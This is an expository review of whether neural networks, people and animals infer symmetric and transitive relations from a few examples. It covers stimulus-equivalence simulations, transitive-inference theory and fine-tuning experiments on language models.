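# Do neural networks infer symmetry and transitivity, or must every relation be taught?

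## Relations, closure and what a learner has to infer

Relational inference means using facts about some pairs of things to work out facts about other pairs. Someone who hears that Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl can infer that Ann is taller than Carl, and someone who hears that Alice's husband is Bob can name Bob's wife. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists pigeons, corvids, rats and monkeys among the animals that infer an unseen ranking from rankings they have learned. Researchers now run the same kind of test on artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An ordinary network contains no instruction that height comparisons can be chained together or that marriage applies in both directions. Only experiments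 can show whether it infers the missing facts anyway, and the results vary with the relation, the network and how the question is asked.

### The vocabulary of relations

In logic, a relation holds or fails for ordered pairs of items, as "is taller than" and "is married to" do. *Relations*, a chapter of the Open Logic Project's textbook, treats a relation as the set of pairs for which it holds, and counts any set of pairs as a relation, however contrived. Most relations in this wide sense have no regularity.

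A relation is symmetric if it holds from B to A whenever it holds from A to B, as "is a sibling of" does. It is antisymmetric if it never holds in both directions between two different items, as with "is an ancestor of". "Admires" is neither, since some admiration is mutual and some is not. A relation is transitive if it holds from A to C whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C. "Is an ancestor of" is transitive, but "is the mother of" is not. A symmetric relation need not be transitive. Liben-Nowell (2021), in *Relations*, illustrates symmetry with blood relatives, and this relation is not transitive because a child is a blood relative of both parents, who are not usually blood relatives of each other. An equivalence relation is symmetric and transitive, and also holds from every item to itself. One example is "has the same birthday as", which divides people into separate classes.

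Two operations make new relations from existing ones. The inverse of a relation flips every pair, so "is a child of" becomes "is a parent of" and "husband of" becomes "wife of". A symmetric relation is its own inverse. Composition chains two relations through a shared middle item. In Liben-Nowell's example, "is allergic to" links people to ingredients, "is contained in" links ingredients to dishes, and their composition links people to the dishes they should avoid. The question "Where was Ann's mother born?" composes "mother of" with "born in". Machine-learning researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Ann's mother, who is not named in the question, the bridge entity.

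A relation can be composed with itself. "Mother of" chained with "mother of" gives "maternal grandmother of", which is a different relation, while "taller than" chained with "taller than" gives only pairs that "taller than" already contains. Let R∘R be the relation that holds from A to C when some B exists with R from A to B and R from B to C. Then R is transitive exactly when R∘R ⊆ R. A transitive inference is therefore a two-hop question in which both hops and the answer use the same relation. For "taller than", every comparison can be made from one number per person, their height, without looking up the person in the middle, but two arbitrary relations such as "mother of" and "born in" share no such number.

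The logical closure of a set of facts is those facts plus everything that follows from them by stated rules. For example, adding every pair that follows by transitivity to the relation "is a child of" gives "is a descendant of". Symmetry and transitivity only add pairs to a relation, while antisymmetry rules pairs out.

### Seven ranked items

Suppose there are seven players, A to G, and in each of the 21 possible pairs exactly one player outranks the other. A learner hears the results for the six neighbouring pairs: A outranks B, B outranks C, and so on down to F outranks G. If the learner knows that the relation is transitive, it can infer the other 15 results. For example, A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C, and A then outranks D because C outranks D.

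Without that knowledge, each of the other 15 pairs can go either way, which makes 2^15 = 32,768 possible sets of results. All of them fit what the learner has heard, and exactly one is transitive. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If an unknown function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen m of the inputs, then exactly k^(n−m) functions fit. At each unseen input, those functions divide equally among the k outputs. Here n is 21, k is 2 and m is 6, so 16,384 of the sets put A over C and 16,384 put C over A. A learner that gave every set equal weight could do no better than chance on the unseen pairs. Such results are called "no free lunch" theorems.

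This count still assumes that every pair has one winner. Without that assumption, 36 of the 42 ordered pairs are open, and there are about 69 billion ways to complete them. Transitivity would still supply the 15 missing results, but antisymmetry is needed to rule out G outranking A as well.

Completing a relation transitively is not always correct. Rock-paper-scissors forms a loop. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, give the less obvious example of Texas Hold'em hands, which also form loops when ordered by which is more likely to win one-on-one. This is why Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, describe the pairs outside training as "fundamentally ambiguous". In their view, when a network trained only on neighbouring pairs ranks A above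 C, this reveals a bias but does not by itself show a capability that other networks lack.

### Twelve items in three classes

Suppose an equivalence relation divides twelve items into three classes of four, and a learner is told, for some of the 66 pairs, whether the two items are the same or different in kind. Nine "same" links, three connecting the items in each class, yield all 18 "same" pairs by symmetry and transitivity. The other 48 pairs run between classes, 16 for any two classes, and a single "different" link determines all 16. If any of the other 15 were the same, symmetry and transitivity would make the linked pair the same too, which the learner knows is false. Three "different" links, one for any two classes, therefore determine all 48, so twelve facts are enough to determine all 66 pairs.

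Without the three "different" links, the nine "same" links still gather the items into three groups, but the groups may be separate classes, any two of them may form one class, or all three may. That leaves five possible groupings, all of which obey symmetry and transitivity. In the last, every item is the same as every other. A network that had learned only to answer "same" would make no errors on its nine training examples.

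Those three links are negative examples, which state that a relation does not hold. Ranked items don't need separate negative examples, because each "A outranks B" also implies "B does not outrank A". Cheng and Lippl train on both versions of every pair. For "same", negative examples have to be supplied separately.

A learner can infer a relation from positive examples alone if it assumes something about how they arose. Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, in *Learning and using relational theories*, model a learner that treats its examples as random draws from all the true facts. It favours the smallest relation that fits, since a larger one would probably have produced more scattered examples. For the twelve items, three separate classes contain 18 "same" pairs, while merging two of the classes makes 34, so nine random draws that fit both groupings are (34/18)^9, or about 300, times as probable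 under the separate classes. This inference is not justified if a teacher or an experimenter picked the links by hand.

### Where the assumption can come from

So data about one relation cannot by itself force a learner to infer closure. The learner must assume closure, have it built in by its designer, or learn from other relations that closure tends to hold.

Kemp and colleagues show how a learner can infer symmetry or transitivity from a general bias towards short descriptions, which mentions neither property. In their model, each extra symbol halves a theory's prior probability. For six items in order, listing all 15 pairs takes 60 symbols, while listing the five neighbouring pairs takes 20 and stating the rule of transitivity takes 10, so a learner with this bias will pick the rule. The researchers also had 18 adults study sets of 15 letter pairs and then told them of one new pair containing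 an unfamiliar letter. Almost everyone supplied the reverse pair when the set was symmetric, and most supplied the further pairs that the rule required when it was transitive. Because these people had first studied the full relation, including the pairs that a rule could have generated, they had evidence for the rule that a learner with only the neighbouring pairs lacks.

A simple way to build in closure is to let the learner store only a score for each item and choose the item with the higher score. Its choices are then transitive because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Networks can also learn to infer transitively from training on a different task. Geerts and colleagues found that small networks trained only to answer questions about neighbouring pairs in a prompt did not infer transitively, but networks that had been trained on linear regression did, even though that task (fitting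 a linear function to examples in the prompt) contained no rankings.

This last route still needs the assumption, only a step earlier. Ebtekar and colleagues apply their counting argument to whole problems: after any number of past relations, seen in full, every possible next relation still fits the record, so a hundred transitive relations do not entail that the next will be transitive. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) develops the usual reply, that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are biased towards structure of that kind. Ebtekar and colleagues would not deny that learning succeeds in practice. They want to know which bias explains the success, and propose a bias towards short programs that can draw on information the learner already has. The theorem implies that when a network succeeds at transitivity, something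 other than the six facts contributed; it does not predict that networks will fail.

### Networks, weights and prompts

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means repeatedly presenting an example, measuring the error in the output and slightly adjusting the weights to reduce it. The network represents each item as an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Most current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads let the computation at one position in a text use information from other positions. Their standard training task is next-token prediction, which means predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text before it.

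Such a model can draw on facts that training encoded in its weights or on facts given in the prompt. Researchers call the first learning in the weights and the second learning in context. In both cases, the evidence for inference comes from held-out tests, which use pairs that the experimenter kept out of training, because a correct answer on a training pair may come from memory alone.

### A lookup table, an arrangement or a rule

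The simplest thing a network might learn is a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair. The table can store any set of facts, including loops, but it can't answer for a pair without an entry. For example, an entry for "Alice's husband" doesn't help answer "Bob's wife".

A network might instead arrange the items so that their positions reveal relations nobody stated. For an order, the arrangement can be a line. Cheng and Lippl write the comparison of items j and k as r_j − r_k, the difference of their ranks. Swapping the items flips the sign, which gives antisymmetry, and transitivity follows from the arithmetic. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement for facts that form a graph. The match between two embeddings reflects how many links separate the items, even if those items never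 appeared together in training. In its simplest form the match is a dot product, which is the same in either order, so the relation is automatically symmetric and an order such as "outranks" would not fit. The properties a relation gets therefore depend on the arrangement and how the network reads it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues stress that a lookup table would satisfy the training objective equally well, and they do not think the usual explanations account for why networks tend to learn the arrangement instead.

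Or the network might apply a rule step by step. It would find that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, then conclude that Leo is taller than Zoe. Russin and colleagues give this example and contrast it with the judgement that windmills are larger than toasters, which people make at once without having considered the pair before. A rule works even for people one has never heard of if the premises are available, but longer chains take more steps.

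One network can both learn a ranking and memorise individual pairs. In the simplified network that Cheng and Lippl analyse mathematically, the output for a training pair is the difference in rank between the two items plus a correction specific to that pair. For an unseen pair, the output is the rank difference alone.

Held-out accuracy is the obvious test for a pure lookup table, but it is easy to misread. In a seven-item order, A always wins and G always loses, so a network can get any pair containing A or G right by remembering only that. Geerts and colleagues saw this in networks that otherwise showed no transitive inference. Only six of the 15 held-out pairs contain neither A nor G. Conversely, no ranking can reproduce a loop such as rock-paper-scissors, so a network that does must be storing something about particular pairs.

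The effect of distance can show whether a learner has arranged items along a line or is applying a rule step by step. An arrangement should give better answers for pairs that are far apart, because they are hard to confuse, while a longer chain of steps has more places to go wrong. Russin and colleagues tested this with transformers and 40 people, who learned one order of seven items. On those familiar items, with no useful premises in view, accuracy rose with distance; on new items with the premises shown, it fell. Fifteen of 18 language models showed both trends when questions about the populations of countries replaced the familiar order and invented facts about people's heights replaced the new one. When the models could write out their reasoning, 18 of 19 needed more of it for the invented facts than for the familiar ones, and more again as the distance grew.

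Distance effects are indirect evidence, because they depend on assumptions about where errors arise, and a network could in principle build a ranking from the premises in its prompt. Russin and colleagues therefore also intervened on small transformers and the language model Qwen3-32B. They erased the direction in the embeddings along which the familiar items were ordered. This lowered accuracy on familiar items but left answers after step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Disabling the attention heads that read the premises, two in each small network and 32 in the language model, had the opposite effect.

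## Matching tasks that test symmetry and transitivity together

A ranking can test only transitivity, while an equivalence relation can also test symmetry. The psychologist Murray Sidman and colleagues devised a procedure, known as stimulus equivalence, to test whether people infer such a relation from a few examples. Researchers have run versions of it on neural networks since the early 1990s.

### What people and animals do

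Each trial presents a sample item and several others to choose from. The items are arbitrary, so their appearance doesn't indicate which belong together. During training, the experimenter rewards the subject for choosing B1 when the sample is A1 and C1 when the sample is B1, and does the same for the other classes (A2, B2, C2 and so on). The wrong choices in a trial usually come from the other classes, so training also provides negative examples, such as B2 and B3 when the sample is A1. The experimenter then tests the subject without rewards. Choosing A1 when the sample is B1 shows symmetry, choosing C1 for A1 shows transitivity, and choosing A1 for C1 requires both. Many studies also test reflexivity, the matching of an item to itself.

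People usually pass these tests. Tovar and Westermann (2017), in *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes*, recount some of the classic studies. Sidman and Tailby taught eight children nine matches among spoken letter names and printed Greek letters, in three classes of four, and six of the children then made the untrained matches with high accuracy. Spencer and Chase taught college students three chains of seven nonsense figures. The students answered more slowly the further apart two figures were in the chain, whereas people find it easier to compare items that are further apart in a familiar ranking. The difference is unsurprising, since the members of an equivalence class have no order to distinguish them.

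Devany and colleagues tested small groups of children on matches they had not been trained on. Four typically developing children averaged about 85% correct, while four children with learning disabilities and no language scored 42%, where guessing would give 50%. Some psychologists concluded that people pass these tests by giving the items in a class a common name, but Tovar and Westermann point out that one underlying cause could impair both language and matching.

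*Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) reports that nearly all earlier demonstrations of symmetry in humans were flawed because they had accidentally trained the backward pairs or shown both items at the same time. Navarro and Wasserman removed the backward training, then added a one-second gap between the sample and the choices, and people still showed symmetry.

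Results with animals are mixed, and symmetry has been the hardest property to find. Tovar and Westermann cite failed attempts to get monkeys and pigeons to make matches they weren't trained on. Other attempts have succeeded, and Peter Urcuioli developed a theory that predicts when pigeons pass all three tests.

Sidman thought equivalence follows directly from reward. Steven Hayes and colleagues thought people learn it from many earlier relations and then generalise. To decide between these views, a modeller can control a network's whole history, which nobody can do with an adult's.

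### Teaching other sets in full

In *Stimulus equivalence and connectionism*, Barnes and Hampson (1993) used eight sets of items, with the same 21 types of task for each. After they trained a network on only six of the tasks for the eighth set, it answered the other 15 correctly, but only if they had also explicitly trained it on at least three of the other seven sets.

Lyddy, Barnes-Holmes and Hampson (2001), in *A Transfer of Sequence Function via Equivalence in a Connectionist Network*, varied the amount of this earlier training. Their network had 56 input units: nine for each of four sets of items, 18 that marked which item was the sample and two for a separate task. On the fourth set, they trained A1 with B1 and A1 with C1, and did the same for the other two classes, always with the wrong items among the choices. They then tested whether the network would choose C1 for B1, which requires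 both symmetry and transitivity. After full training on one other set, an average of 0.6 output units were wrong on the test. The average fell to 0.2 after two sets and to zero after three.

Tovar and Torres-Chávez noticed in 2012 that the sample-marking units carry the same pattern for corresponding trials in every set. A network that has learned the right answer to a type of trial on the first three sets can therefore repeat it on the fourth without using what it learned about the new items. It would then only appear to have learned from old relations how to complete a new one. The output coding makes this repetition easier, because one group of units encodes the set and another group, shared by all the sets, encodes the item's place within it.

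Lyddy and colleagues ran a control network that skipped the matching trials for the fourth set, and it failed the test. But that network had never received the new C items in training, so the connections from them still had their random starting values. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the other network had inferred anything.

Tovar and Torres-Chávez (2012) avoided the problem by dropping the sample marker, and Vernucio and Debert (2016), in *Computational Simulation of Equivalence Class Formation Using the go/no-go Procedure*, adapted their design. Each item has one input unit. A trial switches on two units, and the output indicates whether those items match. Training covers four matching pairs (A1B1, A2B2, B1C1, B2C2) and four non-matching ones (A1B2, A2B1, B1C2, B2C1). The test covers A1C1 and A2C2, which should match, and A1C2 and A2C1, which should not. Both teams also trained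 all three pairs of an extra class, X, Y and Z. With this extra class, five of six networks passed in the 2012 study and four of six in the 2016 study. Only two of Vernucio and Debert's six networks passed without it.

Three of the other four got every test pair exactly wrong, and the last came close. Those answers fit the training data just as well as the right ones. A network could put each item on one of two sides and treat items on the same side as matching, with A1, B1 and C1 on the left and the rest on the right. Or it could treat items on opposite sides as matching, with A1, B2 and C1 on the left and A2, B1 and C2 on the right. Both schemes get all eight training pairs right, but under the second A1 does not match C1, because "is on the opposite side from" is symmetric but not transitive. The extra class rules out the second scheme, because with only two sides X, Y and Z can't all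 be opposite one another. Tovar, Torres-Chávez and Ruiz (2015), in *Effects of Verbal-Labeled Responses on Stimulus Class Formation*, also describe the training without such a class as ambiguous.

There is good reason to expect an extra class to help. Vernucio and Debert call it essential, but the evidence that it helped is weaker than that implies, since a difference between four passes in six and two in six could easily be chance.

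Modellers accused of teaching their networks the answer reply that people have had such teaching too. Lyddy and colleagues intend the extra sets to stand in for the experience of equivalence that adults get from everyday language. A little evidence supports this. Luciano and colleagues taught a 19-month-old to match objects and sounds in both directions, and the child then passed equivalence tests on new items. But they had no control condition, so the child might have passed anyway. If the reply is right, the networks are better models of people, but in both, the inference comes from experience with other relations, not from the few trained pairs.

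### Building the inference in

The input coding can also make symmetry impossible to test. In the networks without a sample marker, A1 with C1 switches on the same two units as C1 with A1. In *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*, Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of most earlier simulations, including the 2018 work of Ninness and colleagues. The Ninness group's program, EVA, offers deeper networks and a choice of training arrangements.

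Tovar and Westermann's own model needs no training on other sets. It has one unit per item, and every pair of units has a two-way connection that starts at zero. A correct choice strengthens the connection between the sample and the chosen item, and a wrong choice weakens it. After about 11 rounds of training on A1–B1 and B1–C1, presenting B1 and C1 also activates A1. The connection between two units grows when both are strongly active, so A1 and C1 become linked although they never appeared together.

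When Tovar and Westermann simulated Sidman and Tailby's experiment, every trained and untrained connection within a class ended above 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. They also reproduced the failure of the children without language in Devany's study by halving the learning rate and slightly raising the activity needed to strengthen a connection. In their simulation of Spencer and Chase's chains, average connection strength fell from 0.83 for trained pairs to 0.70 for pairs with one item between them and 0.07 for pairs with five. Some of that decline came from unequal practice. When every trained pair got equal practice, connections across one or two items were almost as strong as the trained ones, while those across four or five were zero.

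These figures are connection strengths, which Tovar and Westermann compare with people's accuracy and speed. They show that a simple process could produce the human pattern. They are no evidence that a network can discover symmetry, because the model's two-way connections supply it. The spreading activity would also link the ends of a chain whether or not the relation was transitive. Tovar and Westermann acknowledge that their model cannot represent being told that two items are unrelated.

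Abolpour Mofrad, Yazidi and colleagues, in *Equivalence Projective Simulation as a Framework for Modeling Formation of Stimulus Equivalence*, built an agent that learns from rewards and stores what it learns in a network of memories. In a later version, this network keeps changing during the tests. Carrillo and Betancort (2024), in *Testing Stimulus Equivalence in Transformer-Based Agents*, credit both versions with reproducing the results of prominent human experiments, including the effects of different training arrangements. These models, too, were designed for the task, so their success is weak evidence of what a general-purpose network would infer.

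### What "does not match" trials teach

Carrillo and Betancort ran the procedure on two small transformers with about ten million parameters and no earlier training. In the GPT-style network, each position in the input can draw only on earlier positions, while in the BERT-style network it can draw on both earlier and later ones. They used four classes of seven items and arranged the training pairs in three ways: a chain (A–B, B–C and so on), one-to-many (A is always the sample) and many-to-one (A is always the right choice). Both networks passed every test with the chain and failed with the other arrangements. Both also failed with all three arrangements when dummy items replaced the wrong choices, which removed the negative examples between classes.

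Carrillo and colleagues then examined what the negative examples contributed, using four classes of six members. They tested the two transformers, a feedforward network and a simple lookup table. The table stores 1 for a rewarded pair, 0 for an unrewarded pair and about 0.5 for a pair absent from training, and chooses the item with the highest value. They also varied the wrong choices. In the usual procedure, the wrong choices for A1–B1 are B2, B3 and B4. In the expanded version, which the 2024 study had used, they are all 18 members of the other classes. Each trial offers three choices, so guessing is correct 33% of the time.

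| Learner | Arrangement | Wrong choices | Reflexivity | Symmetry | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-style | Chain | Expanded | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-style | Chain | Expanded | 72% | 96% | 84% |
| Feedforward | Chain | Expanded | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Lookup table | Chain | Expanded | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| Feedforward | Many-to-one | Expanded | 84% | 34% | 93% |
| Lookup table | Many-to-one | Expanded | 93% | 23% | 100% |
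| GPT-style | Many-to-one | Usual | 4% | 82% | 4% |

The lookup table scores 95% on symmetry by elimination. Training on B1–C1 with the expanded wrong choices also records zeros for B1 with A2, A3 and A4. When the test offers A1, A2 and A3 for B1, the table has no entry for A1 but has zeros for the other two, so it chooses A1. Once training has ruled out all 18 items outside a sample's class, only members of that class remain, and the table can answer correctly without inferring any relation.

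Elimination works only for items that served as samples in training. In the chain, this excludes F, the last item. In the many-to-one arrangement, it excludes A, which is the sample in every symmetry test and in no transitivity test. This explains the 23% on symmetry and the 100% on transitivity. In the one-to-many arrangement, only A was a sample, and no learner reached 70% on any test. The feedforward network has nearly the same profile as the table, which is good evidence that it also used elimination.

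Elimination less clearly explains the BERT-style network's results. The network beat the table on all three tests, so it must have got most of the F trials right, where the table could do no better than chance. Carrillo and colleagues regard the performances as comparable, and they ran each condition only once, so the difference may not replicate.

The usual wrong choices make the test harder because they leave no zeros in the table. On the chain, every learner scored below 62% on every test. The dummy items give the cleanest test, because a learner that applied symmetry and transitivity to its positive matches would pass. It would have learned that B1 goes with A1 and have no information about A2. On the chain with the usual number of wrong choices, no learner reached 36%.

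With the usual wrong choices, the GPT-style network scores 82% for symmetry, the only score above 70%, but its 4% on the other two tests is far worse than guessing. A scheme like the opposite-sides one would produce this pattern, because A1 would match B1 in either order, but B1 would not match C1 and A1 would not match itself. Carrigan and Sidman predicted something similar for people who learn which item to reject instead of which to select. If they learn to reject B2 when shown A1, and C1 when shown B2, chaining the two leads them to reject C1 when shown A1, even though C1 is the right answer. Johnson and Sidman found such reversals in people. Other psychologists think that negative examples help people form classes, and the question is still open.

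People can form classes under all three arrangements. Networks differ even in which arrangement is easiest for them. Lyddy and Barnes-Holmes reported in 2007 that their network passed with one-to-many training and failed with a chain, the reverse of the transformer results. Their network had the sample marker and earlier training on another class, and the transformers had neither.

Carrillo and Betancort left out earlier training so that unknown prior exposure could not affect the results. If the modellers are right about where people get the ability, this omission also makes the comparison with adults unfair. A closer match to adults would be a transformer that had first learned other equivalence classes, or a language model whose training text contains many facts in both orders.

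## Ordered lists: from A over B and B over C to A over C

An ordered list tests transitivity without symmetry. In the transitive inference task, the experimenter picks a hidden ranking of arbitrary items, such as abstract pictures. On each trial, the subject sees two items and earns a reward for choosing the higher-ranked one. Training uses only neighbours in the ranking (A with B, B with C and so on), and the test uses pairs further apart.

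### From children to hens

Jean Piaget believed that children can't make such inferences until they are about seven. In 1971 Peter Bryant and Thomas Trabasso proposed that younger children fail because they forget the premises. According to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, they also wanted to fix a problem with three-item tests, in which the only unseen pair is the two end items and a child can get it right without any inference. They therefore used five rods and trained children thoroughly on the four neighbouring pairs. They could then ask about B and D, each of which had been the longer rod in one pair and the shorter in another. Children aged four to six succeeded, as *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* recounts. Researchers adapted the procedure for monkeys a few years later, and according to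 *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons* the monkeys did about as well as people. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that adult hens can do it too.

People and animals are usually more accurate on pairs whose items are far apart in the ranking, even though they have practised only neighbours. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect. Pairs that include the first or last item are also easier. The distance effect suggests that subjects place the items along something like a line. Each trial shows only two items, so a theory of the task has to explain how this arrangement arises from separate pairs.

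### Scores for items, entries for pairs

Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) found in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* that very simple learning methods produce a ranking. Suppose a network receives two items, one in each of two input slots. It is trained to output +1 if the first item ranks higher and −1 if the second does, and a positive output counts as choosing the first.

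One possibility is that the network codes the two items additively. Its output is then a number for the item in the first slot plus a number for the item in the second. If training includes both orders of every pair, the second set of numbers comes out as the negative of the first, and the output for items j and k is r_j − r_k, the difference between two ranks. This output can't be intransitive, because

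r_A − r_C = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C).

If A beats B and B beats C, both brackets are positive, so A beats C. With seven items, any ranks that give the right answers on the six neighbouring pairs also give the right answers on the other 15. The additive code therefore rules out the other 32,767 ways of filling in those 15 answers, without an explicit transitivity rule.

At the other extreme, the network codes each pair as a unit, which makes it a lookup table. The entry for A and C then stays at zero no matter how long the network trains on the neighbouring pairs.

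The additive code does not by itself produce antisymmetry. Suppose a network is trained on four items with the winner always in the first slot. It has to make A's first-slot number and B's second-slot number add up to 1, and likewise for B with C and C with D. The smallest numbers that do this are all 0.5. If B is then put first and A second, B's first-slot number is 0.5 and A's second-slot number is still zero, because A never appeared there. The output is 0.5, so the network ranks B above A as well as A above B. Cheng and Lippl avoid this by training on both orders of every pair. Their network is therefore taught the reversed answers for trained pairs and infers only the comparisons between more distant items.

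### Between the two codes

Real networks usually fall between these extremes. Lippl and colleagues showed that a single number, the conjunctivity factor α, determines how a simple network behaves on the task. It depends on how similarly the network represents two trials that share an item. If similarity is scaled so that identical trials have similarity 1 and trials with no item in common have similarity 0, then α = 1 − 2s, where s is the similarity of two trials that share one item in the same slot. When s is 1/2, α is 0 and the code is additive, meaning that each item contributes its own separate part of the representation. When s is 0, α is 1 and the network is a lookup table, in which A with B is no more like A with C than like D with E. α is about 0.15 for a network with one hidden layer of random, fixed weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive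 ones unchanged.

For values between 0 and 1, the network uses ranks for every pair and adds corrections for the trained pairs. Many combinations of ranks and corrections fit the training data exactly, and the learner's bias determines which one it learns. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, reaches the solution with the smallest weights if it adjusts only the output layer and starts from zero.

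Four items with α = 0 show what this means. The three trained pairs require A to be 1 above B, B to be 1 above C and C to be 1 above D. Ranks of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would do, but their squares add up to 14. Centring the ranks on zero gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, whose squares add up to 5, and no other solution has a smaller total. The output for A over C is then 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and for A over D it is 3. Cheng and Lippl call the size of the output in the correct direction the margin. Their formula for the ranks gives these values for other networks trained to fit the three pairs exactly:

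| α | Ranks of A, B, C, D | Margin on trained pairs | A over C | A over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 0.95, 0.28, −0.28, −0.95 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.36, 0.07, −0.07, −0.36 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The margins on unseen pairs shrink as α rises but stay positive for every α below 1, so the network still answers correctly. The distance effect appears because A over D adds up three steps and A over C only two. At α = 0.5 the trained pairs have the largest margin, which matches some human studies in which people do best on the pairs they practised.

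The theory also explains why the ends of the list are easier. The ranks are closer together in the middle than at the ends. In a seven-item list with α = 0.15, A is 0.58 above B, but C is only 0.26 above D and 0.53 above E. With α = 0, the steps would all be equal.

A noiseless network is right every time whether its margin is 0.53 or 3, so margin size alone doesn't give an error rate. To predict the error rates of people or language models, Cheng and Lippl assume that random variation disturbs the output and flips answers with smaller margins more often.

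The theory covers only networks in which the internal representation of a pair is fixed and the final readout learns. Lippl and colleagues also examined networks that substantially change their internal representations during training. Such changes usually help networks generalise, but on this task these networks generalised poorly. They too kept their weights small, but in the hidden layers as well as the readout, which produced a local code without transitivity.

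However, other networks that learn their representations have succeeded. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports networks that had no obvious transitive structure before training but generalised perfectly, even on a version of the task that required working memory. The networks learned different solutions, one of them particularly intuitive, but people tested on the working-memory version did not behave like the networks that used it. So a successful network doesn't necessarily work the way people do, even when both show the distance effect.

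### One exception in the list

Many real orders are transitive apart from a few exceptions. Cheng and Lippl added an exception to the task, using a list of nine items, A to I. They trained on the eight neighbouring pairs and on F over D, which contradicts the order. This creates a loop in which D beats E, E beats F and F beats D. A learner should memorise the loop while still ranking A, B and C above G, H and I.

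A purely additive network can't store the loop among D, E and F. It gives all three the same rank and orders everything else correctly. A lookup table stores the loop but infers no relation it wasn't taught. Networks between these two extremes can both store the loop and infer untaught relations, but not reliably, and their errors are predictable.

The preference for small weights explains this. The list now has two orderly runs, A to D and F to I. The smallest ranks that fit each run by itself are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Using them for both runs puts C at −0.5 and G at 0.5, so G beats C. It also puts F well above D, so the network must correct the pairs D–E and E–F individually. When these corrections need large weights (α is small), the network keeps D, E and F nearly level and preserves the order. When small weights are enough (α is large), the ranks move towards those of the two separate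 runs.

In Cheng and Lippl's formula, a network with α = 0.15 that fits its training data exactly gives C over G a margin of 0.30, compared with 0.70 in the same list without the exception. The margin reaches zero at α = 1/3. Above that value, the network ranks G over C, although its training data included C over D, D over E, E over F and F over G. Without the exception, no network of this kind with α below 1 would make such an error. A stronger penalty on large weights can cause the same error at lower α, though researchers normally add this penalty to improve generalisation.

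Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned the language models Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (2 and 4 billion) on such lists. Each example was a yes-or-no question about whether one sports team would beat another, or whether one poker hand was likely to beat another. Some teams had invented names, so the models couldn't have learned their order before fine-tuning.

When the ordering had no exceptions, the models generally ranked unseen pairs correctly more often than chance, including pairs from the middle of the list. For the sports teams, accuracy usually rose with the distance between two teams in the list and was higher near the ends. Most models also did better on real poker rankings than on reversed ones, though the smallest Llama did better on the reversed ones. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, gave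 weaker results.

With the exception included, the models still ranked items reliably within A to C and within G to I. They were much less consistent when comparing items between those two groups, and accuracy on some of these comparisons fell below 50%, so the errors were systematic. Lengthening the orderly parts of the list hurt performance more than lengthening the loop, as the theory predicts.

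The closest match to the theory came from training only the final layer of Qwen3.5-4B. As the penalty on weight changes grew, the model's answers about C and G became systematically wrong, while its accuracy within each group fell but stayed above chance. This setup is nearly the one the theory describes, so the agreement is not surprising. The results from fine-tuning whole models match the theory less precisely, but they are better evidence that it applies more widely. The theory also cannot explain the poker results, because it treats all items as interchangeable and leaves out what the model already knows about them.

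### When the premises are in the prompt

In all these networks, training on one pair also changes what the network uses to judge other pairs, so B's rank has to fit both A over B and B over C. A network that reads its premises from a prompt doesn't have to rank the items consistently if it can copy the answer from the prompt.

Geerts and colleagues compared the two situations using small transformers and images of handwritten characters. In the first, seven images, A to G, kept the same ranking throughout training, and the prompt contained only irrelevant pairs with random labels, so the network had to learn the ranking in its weights. It answered unseen pairs above chance at every distance between the items in the ranking, and more accurately as the distance grew. Its internal activity arranged the pairs by signed distance, from G with A at one end to A with G at the other.

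In the second, every prompt used a new ranking. It listed all the neighbouring pairs in both orders with their labels, then repeated one of them for the network to label. The network learned to find the matching pair earlier in the prompt and copy its label. Geerts and colleagues then tested it on pairs that weren't in the list, and it scored at chance unless a pair included one of the easy end items.

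This failure comes more from the training questions than from the architecture. When Geerts and colleagues also trained on questions about non-neighbouring pairs, the same kind of network learned to infer transitively from new prompts, though without a distance effect. The networks trained first on linear regression inferred transitively too, but they showed a distance effect and no sign of the copying mechanism. Fitting a linear function encourages a network to give each item its own number and add the numbers up, which, according to the theory, it must do to infer transitively.

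Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, also taught networks to infer orders by first training them on many other orders. Each training episode used eight new items with a new ranking, and the training included questions about non-neighbouring pairs. Some of the network's weights changed after every trial, while gradient descent slowly tuned the rest across many episodes. In the final tests, Levine and colleagues froze all the weights once the network had seen the neighbouring pairs of a new list, so it could not learn from feedback on the other pairs. The networks could still infer the order. As in Barnes and Hampson's matching experiments, the networks had learned from earlier relations how to complete a new one.

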